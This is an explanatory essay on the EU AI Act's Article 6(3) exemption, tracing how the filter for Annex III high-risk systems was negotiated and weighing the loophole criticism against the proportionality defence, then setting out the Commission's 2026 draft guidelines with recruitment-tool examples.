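# The Article 6(3) exemption in the EU AI Act: is it a loophole for high-risk systems?

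## What Article 6(3) says and how it was negotiated

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, does not regulate most software, and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk AI systems". Companies may sell these systems, and organisations may use them, only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. Article 6(3) contains an exception, commonly known as the filter, under which a company that builds a system for a sensitive purpose can conclude that the system is not high-risk.

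In September 2023, while legislators were still drafting the Act, EDRi (a network of European digital rights groups), Access Now and more than a hundred other organisations called this exception a loophole. Its defenders regard it as a narrow, documented exception that keeps the law proportionate. Both descriptions depend on the wording, which changed a good deal between 2021 and 2024.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

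Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product-safety law already requires an outside body to assess. Many medical devices require this kind of assessment.

The filter applies only to the other route, Article 6(2), which makes a system high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, software that establishes a person's credit score (unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud), and software that determines who gets into a school or university. Whether a system is on the list depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use for which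 its maker designs and presents it. A product that uses a general language model to rank CVs is therefore on the list, even though the model itself is not.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system conforms before selling it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, also have duties. For example, before using many high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, as must banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health cover. A system exempted under Article 6(3) has none of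 these high-risk duties attached to it.

### The wording of the exception

Article 6(3) opens with a general clause. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk where it poses no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Material influence means an effect on the substance of a decision, and so on its outcome. Four conditions follow, and a system needs to meet only one of them:

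- (a) it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming files into categories;
- (b) it improves the result of something a person has already finished, as a tool that polishes the language of a completed report would;
- (c) it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or sway the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- (d) it does preparatory work for an assessment of the kind that Annex III covers.

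Read literally, the general clause applies when a system meets any one of the conditions, and the provider does not have to prove separately that the risk is low.

An Annex III system is always high-risk if it performs profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. A tool that scores job applicants on their work history therefore cannot use the exemption, however small its role in the hiring decision.

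The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it before the system reaches the market, and registers the system in the Act's public EU database. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. It can also change the four conditions. It may add or modify a condition only if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that Annex III contains systems without significant risk, and it must delete one if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

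### Three starting positions

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Article 6(2) of its version classified all systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, without exception. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both had to agree on the law, and each added an exemption to its own version.

Their texts survive side by side in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Council's rotating presidency, then held by Spain, sent to member states' ambassadors on 25 September 2023. (Several later notes have the same title, so dates have to tell them apart.)

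The Council had settled its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. It kept Annex III systems high-risk unless their output was "purely accessory" to the action or decision in question and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk. In a recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law), the Council gave translation for information and document management as examples of accessory output, and added that profiling should "not typically" count as accessory. The Commission would have had a year from the Act's entry into force to specify, in binding implementing acts, when an output was purely accessory. In this version, the exemption depended on the role the output played in a decision.

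Parliament based the test on the risk of harm instead. In January 2023, Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems* described a draft that tied high-risk status to a risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The text that the full Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 required a *significant* risk. Members wanted providers to weigh how severe, intense, probable and lasting the harm might be, and whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. This also changed the default, because the Council treated an Annex III use as high-risk unless an exception applied, whereas Parliament treated it as high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk.

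Parliament paired this looser definition with a notification procedure. A provider that thought its system posed no significant risk had to send a reasoned notification to the national supervisory authority, or to a new EU-level AI Office if it intended the system for use in two or more member states. The authority then had three months to object if it considered the system misclassified.

This was weaker than requiring prior approval. According to Parliament's recital, the notification could be a one-page summary, and the provider could put the system on the market at any time after sending it. But a provider that did so before the three months were up could be fined if it had classified the system wrongly. Even if the authority did not respond, it could still step in later if the system presented a risk. National authorities would also have reported each year how many notifications they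 had received, in which areas, and what they had decided.

### The compromise of September 2023

Negotiators from the three institutions settle EU laws in meetings known as trilogues. The first on the AI Act took place on the day of Parliament's vote and the second in July. For the third, in early October, the Spanish presidency drafted a compromise on classification and explained its reasoning in a September note.

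The presidency called the scheme a "rule-exception approach". Annex III systems would be high-risk by default and exempt only in exceptional cases. Providers would assess for themselves, against three criteria, whether a system was exempt. They would keep their documentation, hand it over on request, and register the system in a database. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on the market, could make random checks and order corrections if a provider had misclassified a system.

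The three criteria were stricter in places than the conditions now in the Act. The first required a narrow procedural task "of low complexity". The second covered a system that did not replace a human assessment and served only to confirm or improve an "accessory factor" in it, which retained some of the Council's vocabulary. The third covered preparatory tasks and was almost the same as the present condition.

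This draft also contained the bar on profiling, already in absolute form. The bar began as a presumption ("not typically") in the Council's recital of December 2022 and had become a rule by September 2023, so it was not a concession won in the final trilogue.

The draft agreement, however, dropped Parliament's notification procedure. In the presidency's table, the column for the draft agreement has no equivalent of Parliament's duty to notify or the three-month period for objections. It has the provider's duty to document and register instead. The presidency did not explain the change in its covering note. It wrote only that documentation, registration and checks would "ensure traceability and oversight".

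The negotiators may have dropped notification to avoid the workload and staffing costs. It would have required national authorities to review every claim within a fixed time, and governments would have had to pay for the staff, whereas random checks let authorities choose their cases. The Council had also never asked for notification. This explanation is inferred from the texts and doesn't rest on any negotiator's account.

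The documentation required of providers changed less than the authority's role. Parliament would have accepted a one-page summary from providers, and the September draft required a database entry naming the condition they relied on, with a short summary of the grounds. The authority's duty to review within three months became a power to check.

According to the presidency, the one remaining difference was that Parliament wanted to modify the three criteria further to give providers more flexibility in deciding whether their systems were high-risk. This does not fit well with the usual picture of a protective Parliament and permissive governments. The account deserves some caution because the presidency was describing the other negotiating party in a paper where it asked the ambassadors for room to make concessions. However, the account is consistent with what the two sides later agreed.

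### What the negotiators settled in October and December

The third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October 2023, ended without agreement on classification. The Council of the European Union's note of 17 October called the talks on it "inconclusive" and said the presidency would resume them on 24 October with the mandate the ambassadors had given it on 29 September. In the meantime, Parliament's own lawyers had criticised the exemptions in an informal paper. Parliament's lead negotiators revised their text but, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, largely kept the exemption conditions.

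Policymakers agreed on the classification provisions at the fourth trilogue. IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), a news item from the privacy professionals' association, reported on 25 October that they had reached agreement the day before. The presidency confirmed this in the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November 2023, which also contains the agreed wording. The current Article 6(3) uses that wording, apart from small drafting changes.

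The later text moved the conditions in the September draft from Annex III to Article 6 itself. Article 6(2) returned to the Commission's plain 2021 sentence, under which Annex III systems are high-risk, and the filter became an express derogation from it. The opening clause now included the phrase about not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The first condition no longer included "of low complexity", and the second referred to improving "a previously completed human activity" instead of to accessory factors. A new condition, the present point (c), covered decision-making patterns.

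That fourth condition must have entered the text within about a month. It is absent from the draft of 25 September, but Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), a law firm's briefing of 26 October, lists the detection of deviations from decision-making patterns among four grounds for exemption. It is harder to establish who proposed it, because the November table lists the Commission, the Council or Parliament as the source of many rows but gives no source for this one.

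The firm's list also differs slightly from the November text. It omits preparatory tasks and instead includes systems that do not influence a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or make a job offer. Either the lawyers were paraphrasing a text they knew second-hand, or negotiators were still revising the list in the six technical meetings that followed. On 24 October the two sides had a mechanism, but perhaps not its final wording.

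Two of these changes, adding the fourth condition and removing "low complexity", gave providers more room to use the exception, which the presidency had said Parliament wanted. The reference to material influence narrows it, because it makes the whole exception depend on the system's effect on a decision, much as the Council's "purely accessory" had done.

| Text | Is an Annex III use high-risk? | Procedure for the exception |
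|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Always | None |
| Council, December 2022 | Yes, unless the output is purely accessory to the decision | Commission defines "purely accessory" in implementing acts |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Only if it poses a significant risk | Provider notifies an authority, which has three months to object |
| Presidency draft, September 2023 | Yes, unless one of three criteria applies; always if it profiles people | Provider assesses, documents and registers; authorities may check |
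| Agreed text, November 2023 | Yes, unless one of four conditions applies; always if it profiles people | Provider assesses, documents and registers; authorities may check |

The fifth and last trilogue, from 6 to 8 December 2023, changed the filter little, although most accounts of the Act focus on that meeting. In its November note, the presidency listed twelve topics for political decision in December, including the banned practices, foundation models and fines, but not classification. The rows for Article 6 were green, which meant that the provisions needed only confirmation. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January, the presidency likewise placed the compromise on classification in the first four trilogues.

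The December negotiations did change Annex III, the list to which the filter applies. Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition in several settings, the sorting of people by sensitive biometric traits, and most use of facial recognition on recorded footage. Negotiators accepted narrower bans and put much of the remainder into Annex III as high-risk uses. During the autumn, the Council had also given up an exemption for small firms that use their own AI for credit scoring or insurance pricing, so Annex III expanded in the same months that the filter took shape.

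### Adoption and the present timetable

The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, and Parliament voted in March. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and was published on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the December deal, most of the Act was to apply after 24 months, which put the start of the Annex III rules at 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems under the product route were to apply after 36 months.

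On 7 May 2026, three months before the first deadline, negotiators agreed to postpone both dates, as IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported. The resulting law, known as the AI Omnibus, is the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, providers of Annex III systems don't have to meet the high-risk obligations, so they don't need the Article 6(3) filter to avoid them.

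## The case that it is a loophole, and the case for it

No provider has needed the exemption yet, so there is no record of how companies use it. Its critics and defenders disagree about incentives and legal design, and most took their positions while the text was still changing.

### The critics' argument

Critics hold that a system's use should determine the duties that apply to it. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, software for screening job applicants was high-risk because of its purpose. Article 6(3) also makes the classification depend on whether the system poses a significant risk in that use, and it lets the provider make that assessment.

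The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk, and it has a financial interest in deciding that it is not. A high-risk system needs a quality management system, automatic logs, a conformity assessment and a CE marking (the mark that shows a product meets EU rules), among other things, while an exempt system needs a written assessment and an entry in the EU database. No authority checks the provider's decision before the product goes on sale. A provider can therefore avoid the high-risk rules by its own decision even when they should apply to it.

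This describes the final text accurately, but under the Commission's proposal, too, providers had to work out for themselves whether their products matched an entry in Annex III. The filter changes the kind of judgement involved. An outsider can usually tell from a brochure that software screens job applicants, but not whether it materially influences who gets the job, because that depends on what recruiters do with its output.

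Providers also have few concrete standards for deciding whether a system is exempt. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes many of the Act's classification criteria as abstract, which leaves part of the concrete risk assessment to the provider or deployer. It found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its 2025 guidelines. Legislators chose a list to give companies and the public legal certainty, and the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung think self-assessment defeats that purpose.

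### The statement of September 2023

On 7 September 2023, 118 organisations argued to the negotiators that the exemption was a loophole, according to AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). The signatories included Access Now, EDRi, Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC, as well as less expected groups such as two Swedish pensioners' associations and the Swedish Asthma and Allergy Association. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, did not sign, but it published its own policy briefing on the trilogues.

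The full text, Access Now's *Joint statement*, predicts four harms:

- companies would face serious legal uncertainty about which systems were high-risk;
- member states would interpret "high-risk" differently, which would fragment the single market;
- national authorities would not have the resources to monitor developers' self-assessments;
- unscrupulous developers would avoid the basic safety requirements and put responsible ones at a disadvantage.

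The first two predictions concern the wording of the test, which changed after the statement. The signatories objected to the Council's "purely accessory" and Parliament's "significant risk" before the presidency sent its compromise to the ambassadors on 25 September. The four conditions in the final text are more specific than either phrase, and the Commission's guidelines should help national authorities apply them consistently. The other two predictions depend much less on the wording, because an authority without enough staff can't monitor self-assessments under any definition of high-risk.

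The organisations objected most strongly to letting a company "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. This was a little unfair to Parliament's draft, which included a notification procedure that the organisations acknowledged only in a footnote. Their phrase fits the final Act better, because the negotiators later dropped that procedure.

They also blamed the change on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players", but cited no evidence for this in the statement. They demanded that legislators restore the Commission's original language in Article 6. Negotiators restored the Commission's sentence on Annex III systems that autumn, but put the exception directly after it.

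### The effect on public authorities

In an open letter that Amnesty International published as *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, a second group of organisations argued that exempting a system also removes the duties of the organisation that uses it, a point the September statement had left out. Deployers have these duties only if the system is high-risk, so even a police force or a benefits office loses them when a provider exempts its product. The group's main demand was that public bodies assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, and a provider's decision to exempt a system removes that assessment too.

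The letter's claim that public authorities would escape "all AI Act obligations" to protect people is too strong. The Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, apply whether or not a system is high-risk, and so does data protection law. But the letter's main point is correct, and it makes the incentive problem worse, because a buyer has less work to do if its supplier claims the exemption. The buyer may know better than anyone else outside the supplier how much the system influences decisions, but it has a reason not to question the claim.

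A public authority can also be the provider. The letter referred to developers "from the public or the private sector". A ministry that builds its own system for examining visa applications would decide for itself whether it had any high-risk duties, both as provider and as deployer.

### The paper from Parliament's lawyers

Critics could also cite Parliament's own lawyers. In October 2023, the press reported on an opinion about the filter from Parliament's legal office. Alexander Schmalenberger then requested the document under the EU's access rules and published the correspondence in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (2023). Parliament replied that its Legal Service had not adopted a formal opinion on the matter. It said it had found one informal document, a "non-paper" of 13 October 2023 on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, and had placed it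 in its public register as EP-PE_AVS(2023)3467.

The paper is evidence that Parliament's lawyers had doubts about the drafts under negotiation in mid-October. It is weaker evidence against the Act itself, because it is informal and because negotiators did not reach their agreement on classification until eleven days later.

### What remained of the criticism in the final text

Once the final wording was available, Friedl and Gasiola (2024), in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, welcomed one part of it. They called the filter "a considerable improvement" on earlier versions because providers now had to register exempted systems. Without registration, they argued, authorities would have had little or no opportunity to detect evasion. (This is fairer to the Council's draft than to Parliament's, which would have told the authorities about each exemption directly.)

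However, they expected companies to "fight hard" to stretch terms such as "preparatory task". They doubted that enforcement authorities would have the resources to investigate systems that providers had declared low-risk, or would make them a priority. They also thought that even preparatory or procedural automation could greatly influence decisions because of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines.

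Automation bias is the hardest of the three to solve by better drafting. Suppose a tool summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews, and an official reads the summary before deciding. The provider can reasonably describe the summary as preparation for the official's assessment. But if the official has forty cases that week and stops opening the transcripts, the tool influences the outcome even if the provider's description was honest, because the official no longer considers anything the summary leaves out.

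### The case for an exception

Defenders of the exemption reply that a list of uses is a crude way to identify risk. The Commission explained why in the questionnaire for its 2025 consultation on the classification rules, which Access Now answered in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). The Commission wrote that some systems on the list do not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. Software that only converts CVs into a common format before a recruiter reads them may be part of "recruitment or selection", which Annex III covers. Without the exemption, its maker could face the same requirements as a company whose software decides which applicants to reject.

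The legal basis for this reply is proportionality, the principle that EU law should not impose more than its aims require. The Act's recitals call for rules that fit the intensity and scope of the risks. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim as balancing innovation and the benefits of AI against the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. On this view, exempting harmless systems is part of what makes the scheme risk-based.

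Some of the filter's critics accept its premise that a list of high-risk uses can cover too much. Smuha and Yeung repeat an older objection that lists cover too much and too little at once. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, concludes that the list-based approach serves neither fundamental rights nor legal certainty for businesses. Cabral would have preferred a general test of risk, but that would have moved the law further from the Commission's 2021 text, which the signatories of the September statement wanted back, and left open who applies the test.

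It is harder to say how many harmless systems a bare list would catch. The Council presidency gave no figure when it explained the compromise in September 2023. CCIA, a technology trade association, used Ebers's study to argue that the Act overregulates and that its high-risk classification lacks adequate empirical support. CCIA was criticising the classification system as a whole, but if legislators had too little evidence that the listed uses are dangerous, the exemption's defenders also need evidence that many listed systems are harmless. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* drew on 15 semi-structured interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. Interviews can show where companies have difficulty, but not how many listed systems are harmless.

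Legislators could also spare harmless systems by excluding them by name, as Annex III does in several places. It leaves out systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, systems that check travel documents, and tools that help organise a political campaign without putting their output in front of voters. These exclusions raise no conflict of interest, because the legislature decided them in advance. But the legislature can't list every trivial tool beforehand, and software changes faster than EU law. This is the strongest reason for a general filter, and a good one, but it doesn't settle who should apply the filter.

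### High-risk by default, with a record

In a September 2023 note from the Council of the European Union, the presidency defended the exemption by pointing to the default high-risk classification and providers' written assessments. The default matters most when an authority questions an exemption, because the authority can ask for the provider's assessment and test it against the conditions. It has much less effect if no authority asks.

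The same note supports the claim that the filter was about risk and not only about saving companies money. In it, the presidency proposed to drop the Council's exemption for small firms, partly because the effect of a harmful system on people's rights "would not depend on the size of the company". That exemption would have reduced the burden on small firms however much harm their systems could do, whereas the filter is at least based on the system's effect.

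Digital Watch reported that Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, revised the text after their lawyers criticised it, giving market surveillance authorities the power to assess systems and fine providers for misclassifying them. The negotiators thus accepted that companies might misuse the exemption, and chose to penalise misuse afterwards rather than require a decision in advance.

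### Providers already assess themselves

Defenders also reply that the Act relies on providers to assess themselves almost everywhere. A company that accepts that its hiring software is high-risk normally checks for itself that the software meets the requirements, under a procedure called internal control, and does not have to show it to an outside body. Friedl and Gasiola note that the only exception concerns biometric systems. If the EU lets a provider judge whether its risk management and data are good enough, it seems odd to object when a provider judges whether its file-sorting tool is harmless.

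The Commission's original text would not have required an independent examiner to check hiring software before it went on the market, and the comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks otherwise. Smuha and Yeung's criticism of self-assessment therefore goes well beyond the filter. They question whether the Act should let providers of high-risk systems decide which risks are "acceptable", since the people who would suffer the harm might judge very differently.

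But the two kinds of self-assessment have different consequences when the provider is wrong. The provider of a high-risk system assesses whether it has met its duties, and those duties still bind it whatever it concludes. If its hiring software rejects older applicants because the training data contained few of them, it has probably broken a specific rule on data quality. The Act also requires technical documentation and logs that can help an investigator trace the fault. If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

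A provider that claims the exemption assesses for itself whether the high-risk duties apply. If it wrongly exempts software used by an employer, it may have kept no logs and never examined its training data for bias, and the employer has no duty under the Act to report a problem. The mistake therefore removes many of the ways others might have discovered it. An authority must also establish that the exemption was wrong before it can enforce the high-risk requirements.

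The comparison only partly answers the critics. It shows that self-assessment is normal in the Act, so anyone who objects to self-assessment as such is objecting to most of the high-risk regime. It doesn't show that self-assessment under the filter is equivalent to self-assessment elsewhere in the Act. A provider that uses the filter must still document its assessment and register the system in a database, but most of the content of both records comes from the provider, whose judgement is in doubt.

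### A waiver instead of a self-exemption

Friedl and Gasiola proposed a way to keep the exception and remove the conflict of interest. Under their proposal, providers of high-risk systems could apply for a waiver but could not exempt themselves. Friedl and Gasiola gave the idea only a sentence, and they did not specify who would decide or how quickly. An applicant would have to meet the high-risk duties until the authority agreed to lift them. Under the Act, an exempted provider can sell its system without meeting those duties as soon as it has documented and registered its assessment. Parliament's notification procedure would also have allowed providers to sell before the authority responded.

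Requiring companies to apply for the exemption would meet the defenders' main concern, since the maker of a trivial tool could still get it. It would also mean more work for authorities, who would have to read every application, including the obvious ones, and the staff shortage that worries the critics would cause delays. A small company with a harmless product might comply with rules it did not need, or wait months to sell.

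If authorities are understaffed, self-exemption helps providers that have misclassified their systems and puts the people those systems assess at risk, while a waiver system hurts providers, including honest ones. Which is worse depends partly on how many exemption claims are harmless, and neither side's arguments establish that number.

The exemption would matter little if few systems qualified and authorities reliably caught providers that claimed it wrongly. Critics and defenders disagree on both points. Critics expect companies to stretch the four conditions, whereas the presidency described exemptions as exceptional. How widely the exemption applies will depend largely on the Commission's guidelines. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, with examples to help businesses classify their systems, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Defenders expect documentation,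 registration and checks to expose misuse, but critics doubt that authorities will have the staff to use them.

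## How wide the exception is: the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines

The Act states the four conditions in a few lines, and a phrase such as "narrow procedural task" could be read narrowly or broadly. The fullest interpretation so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February (see the legal newsletter datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

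The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), a compliance vendor's guide. The Commission had apparently not adopted one by late November, and it plans to consult the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, before it does. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Board's 18 November meeting without mentioning the guidelines.

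The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and the final version won't be either, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow the guidelines, according to law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

### What each condition allows

Condition (a) exempts narrow procedural tasks. According to the Commission, these can include sorting data into categories or changing its format, structure or presentation. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for qualifies because it takes the grade from the form and doesn't evaluate the pupil, but software that scores or ranks the applications doesn't qualify. Even software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" is not exempt under this condition, because the label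 is a judgement that may affect an official's assessment.

In the Commission's visa example, a system may scan an applicant's documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, suggests next steps or assesses credibility. The Commission would also allow a system that detects incomplete forms so that the authority can return them. That task is less obviously harmless, because an applicant whose complete form is wrongly flagged may miss a deadline, even though the system does not assess the merits of the case.

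Under condition (b), a person must have finished an activity and reached a result, and the system may only improve that result. The Commission stresses that legislators chose the word "improve" over "review". A system may make a text clearer, link conclusions to supporting evidence, or flag errors and contradictions. Its changes must not alter people's rights or their legal or economic position. A system that checks a decision and offers a substantially different one doesn't qualify.

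Flagging errors is an awkward example because a tool that finds contradictions in finished benefit decisions is useful mainly because officials will sometimes change a decision after seeing what it found. The Commission presumably accepts the tool because it doesn't change any decision itself, but its findings can still lead to a different outcome for the claimant.

Condition (c), on patterns in past decisions, fits that situation better and has stricter safeguards. The Commission accepts that this condition gives a system "a more substantive role" than the others. The system may compare a completed human assessment with earlier ones and report a discrepancy, and a person may then revise the assessment. The system may not derive criteria from old decisions and propose a new outcome. The reviewer has to consider the material behind the original assessment as well as the system's output, so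 the system must give information about the discrepancy, not just flag it. A provider whose tool finds errors may therefore prefer condition (b), for which the draft sets no standard of human review.

Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks. The Commission considers the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement. A system that supports an official deciding a benefit claim can qualify if it only finds general background, such as the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and internal guidelines. It no longer qualifies if it evaluates the claim or recommends an outcome.

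One of the recitals also lists indexing, searching, processing and linking as preparatory. Searching is the difficult case, because a search tool has to put some documents first and a busy official may never reach the rest. The Commission rules out evaluative ranking in its visa example, but doesn't explain in its general account of condition (d) how else a search tool should order its results.

### Profiling, human reviewers and connected systems

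A system that profiles people, which involves evaluating them, can't be exempt under any of the four conditions, so it matters what counts as an evaluation. The Commission says an evaluation involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, so grouping people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling. Customs software that assesses a consignment's risk from its routing and description doesn't profile people either, because it evaluates goods.

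The bar also protects people other than those whose case is being considered. One example in the draft is software that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions, which could otherwise fall under condition (c). The software is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

*The Brussels Sphinx's Riddle* (Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that the bar on exempting profiling systems differs between language versions of the Act. In English and German, it overrides the general clause of Article 6(3), so profiling always makes an Annex III system high-risk. The Italian version preserves the general clause and, read literally, would let a provider exempt a profiling system by showing that it poses no significant risk. Bertolini and colleagues consider that result unsatisfactory and raise the possibility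 of a translation error. The Commission applies the strict reading, and the Council presidency's draft of September 2023 already contained an absolute bar, so the Italian wording is unlikely to create much of a loophole.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having it can't show that a system isn't high-risk. According to the Commission, human involvement matters only as evidence of what the system does, for example that it tidies a report someone has already finished. The draft's employment chapter describes software that gives job applicants a risk score after a background check, which the Commission classifies as high-risk. A person formally reviews the files, but an employer with many applicants may drop those with the worst scores before anyone has looked at their files.

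A provider might divide a system into parts that each seem to qualify for the exemption. The Commission therefore assesses connected parts together. If their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person, they count as one high-risk system. A part that would be exempt alone then stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed or structure the output that influences the decision.

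The same rule applies to AI agents, programs that carry out linked actions with some independence, but the draft is inconsistent about how far the rule extends. One paragraph covers agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A later one appears to deny the exemption to any system that is part of an agent, whatever its influence on the decision. Taken literally, this would make an interview-scheduling tool high-risk whenever it was part of an agent, although the Commission exempts scheduling tools elsewhere. The later paragraph also has a wrong cross-reference, so its wording may be a mistake that the final version will correct.

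### A recruitment tool in three versions

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and puts names, degrees and past jobs into separate fields of a database. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the tool needs the exemption, and the Commission would grant it. It regards converting file formats and placing degrees in standard categories as preparatory, provided that the tool gives none of this any evaluative weight. Its closest example is a system that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. (The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the point on preparatory tasks. The result is the same, but a provider has to name the condition it relies on.)

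The company then adds a feature that compares each CV with the job description and lists the five best candidates. This makes the tool high-risk. Recruiters can override the list, but it is a primary input to their decision, and the Commission's test is only whether a tool "appreciably influences" the process. The ranking will usually be profiling as well, which would rule out the exemption by itself.

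Finally, the company could split the product, sell the CV reader and the ranker under separate names, and claim the exemption for the reader. If it intends customers to use them together, the split changes nothing, because the reader supplies the data that the ranker evaluates. The reader could be exempt if it is a truly separate product for employers whose recruiters review the entries themselves. The terms of service alone won't settle whether it is separate, since the European Commission also considers advertising, examples and how the provider positions its product.

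The outcome is harder to predict when the parts come from different companies. The maker of the CV reader may know nothing about the ranker that an employer later connects to it. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, so the employer might become the provider of the combined tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

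Even the first version is closer to being high-risk than it seems. The Commission classifies one sourcing tool as high-risk. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the tool returns a shortlist of matching profiles. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for applicants with five years' experience also gets a list of matching people, and anyone whose CV the software misread is missing from it. The sourcing tool also searches social media and job boards, but the draft doesn't explain when a search becomes a shortlist. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a general web page about the law, doesn't explain this either. It only gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI.

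Other tools in the employment chapter also fall on different sides of the line although they do related work:

| Task | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing job descriptions | Uses tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has listed | Chooses the required qualifications itself |
| Checking applicants | Confirms a bar membership number in an official register | Combines official records and online activity into a risk score |
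| Contacting people | Acknowledges applications and schedules interviews | Selects which social media users see a job advertisement |

The job descriptions are the most telling case, because a tool that chooses the qualifications affects who can get the job even if it never processes an application. The Commission evidently considers the effect on applicants as well as how technical or preliminary the task appears.

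### One condition, with no separate test of risk

The Commission reads Article 6(3) literally, so a system that meets one condition may be exempt without a separate assessment of its risk, even though "certain risks might remain". But in the same paragraph it also requires a narrow interpretation, because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. It adds that the conditions must be read in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the decision.

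These positions are compatible if material influence helps determine whether a system meets a condition. The Commission generally takes this approach in its examples. It refuses the exemption to the sourcing tool, software that scores applicants' answers and targeted job advertisements, each time citing their influence on the outcome as a reason. A provider therefore can't rely on a description that fits a condition if the system in fact shapes decisions.

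Other kinds of risk seem not to affect whether a system is exempt. A CV reader that exposed applicants' personal data could do serious harm and still be exempt from the high-risk rules, although data protection law would apply to it. Because the Act gives exempted systems their own set of rules, Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* puts them in a separate "non-high risk" level, which describes them more accurately than "harmless" would.

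Before the draft guidelines appeared, Bertolini and colleagues argued that terms such as "not materially influencing" were too vague for a provider to know in advance whether its system qualified. The Commission has since answered some of their questions. Under the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system on grounds outside the four conditions, and the exemption does not extend to AI in regulated products.

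They also gave the example of a tool that shows judges sentencing trends, which might only report past patterns or might steer a judge towards a particular sentence. The draft makes this easier to decide, because condition (c) is available only once the judge has completed the assessment. It does less to address their concern that providers will understate a system's influence, because the provider still applies the test.

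### Automation bias

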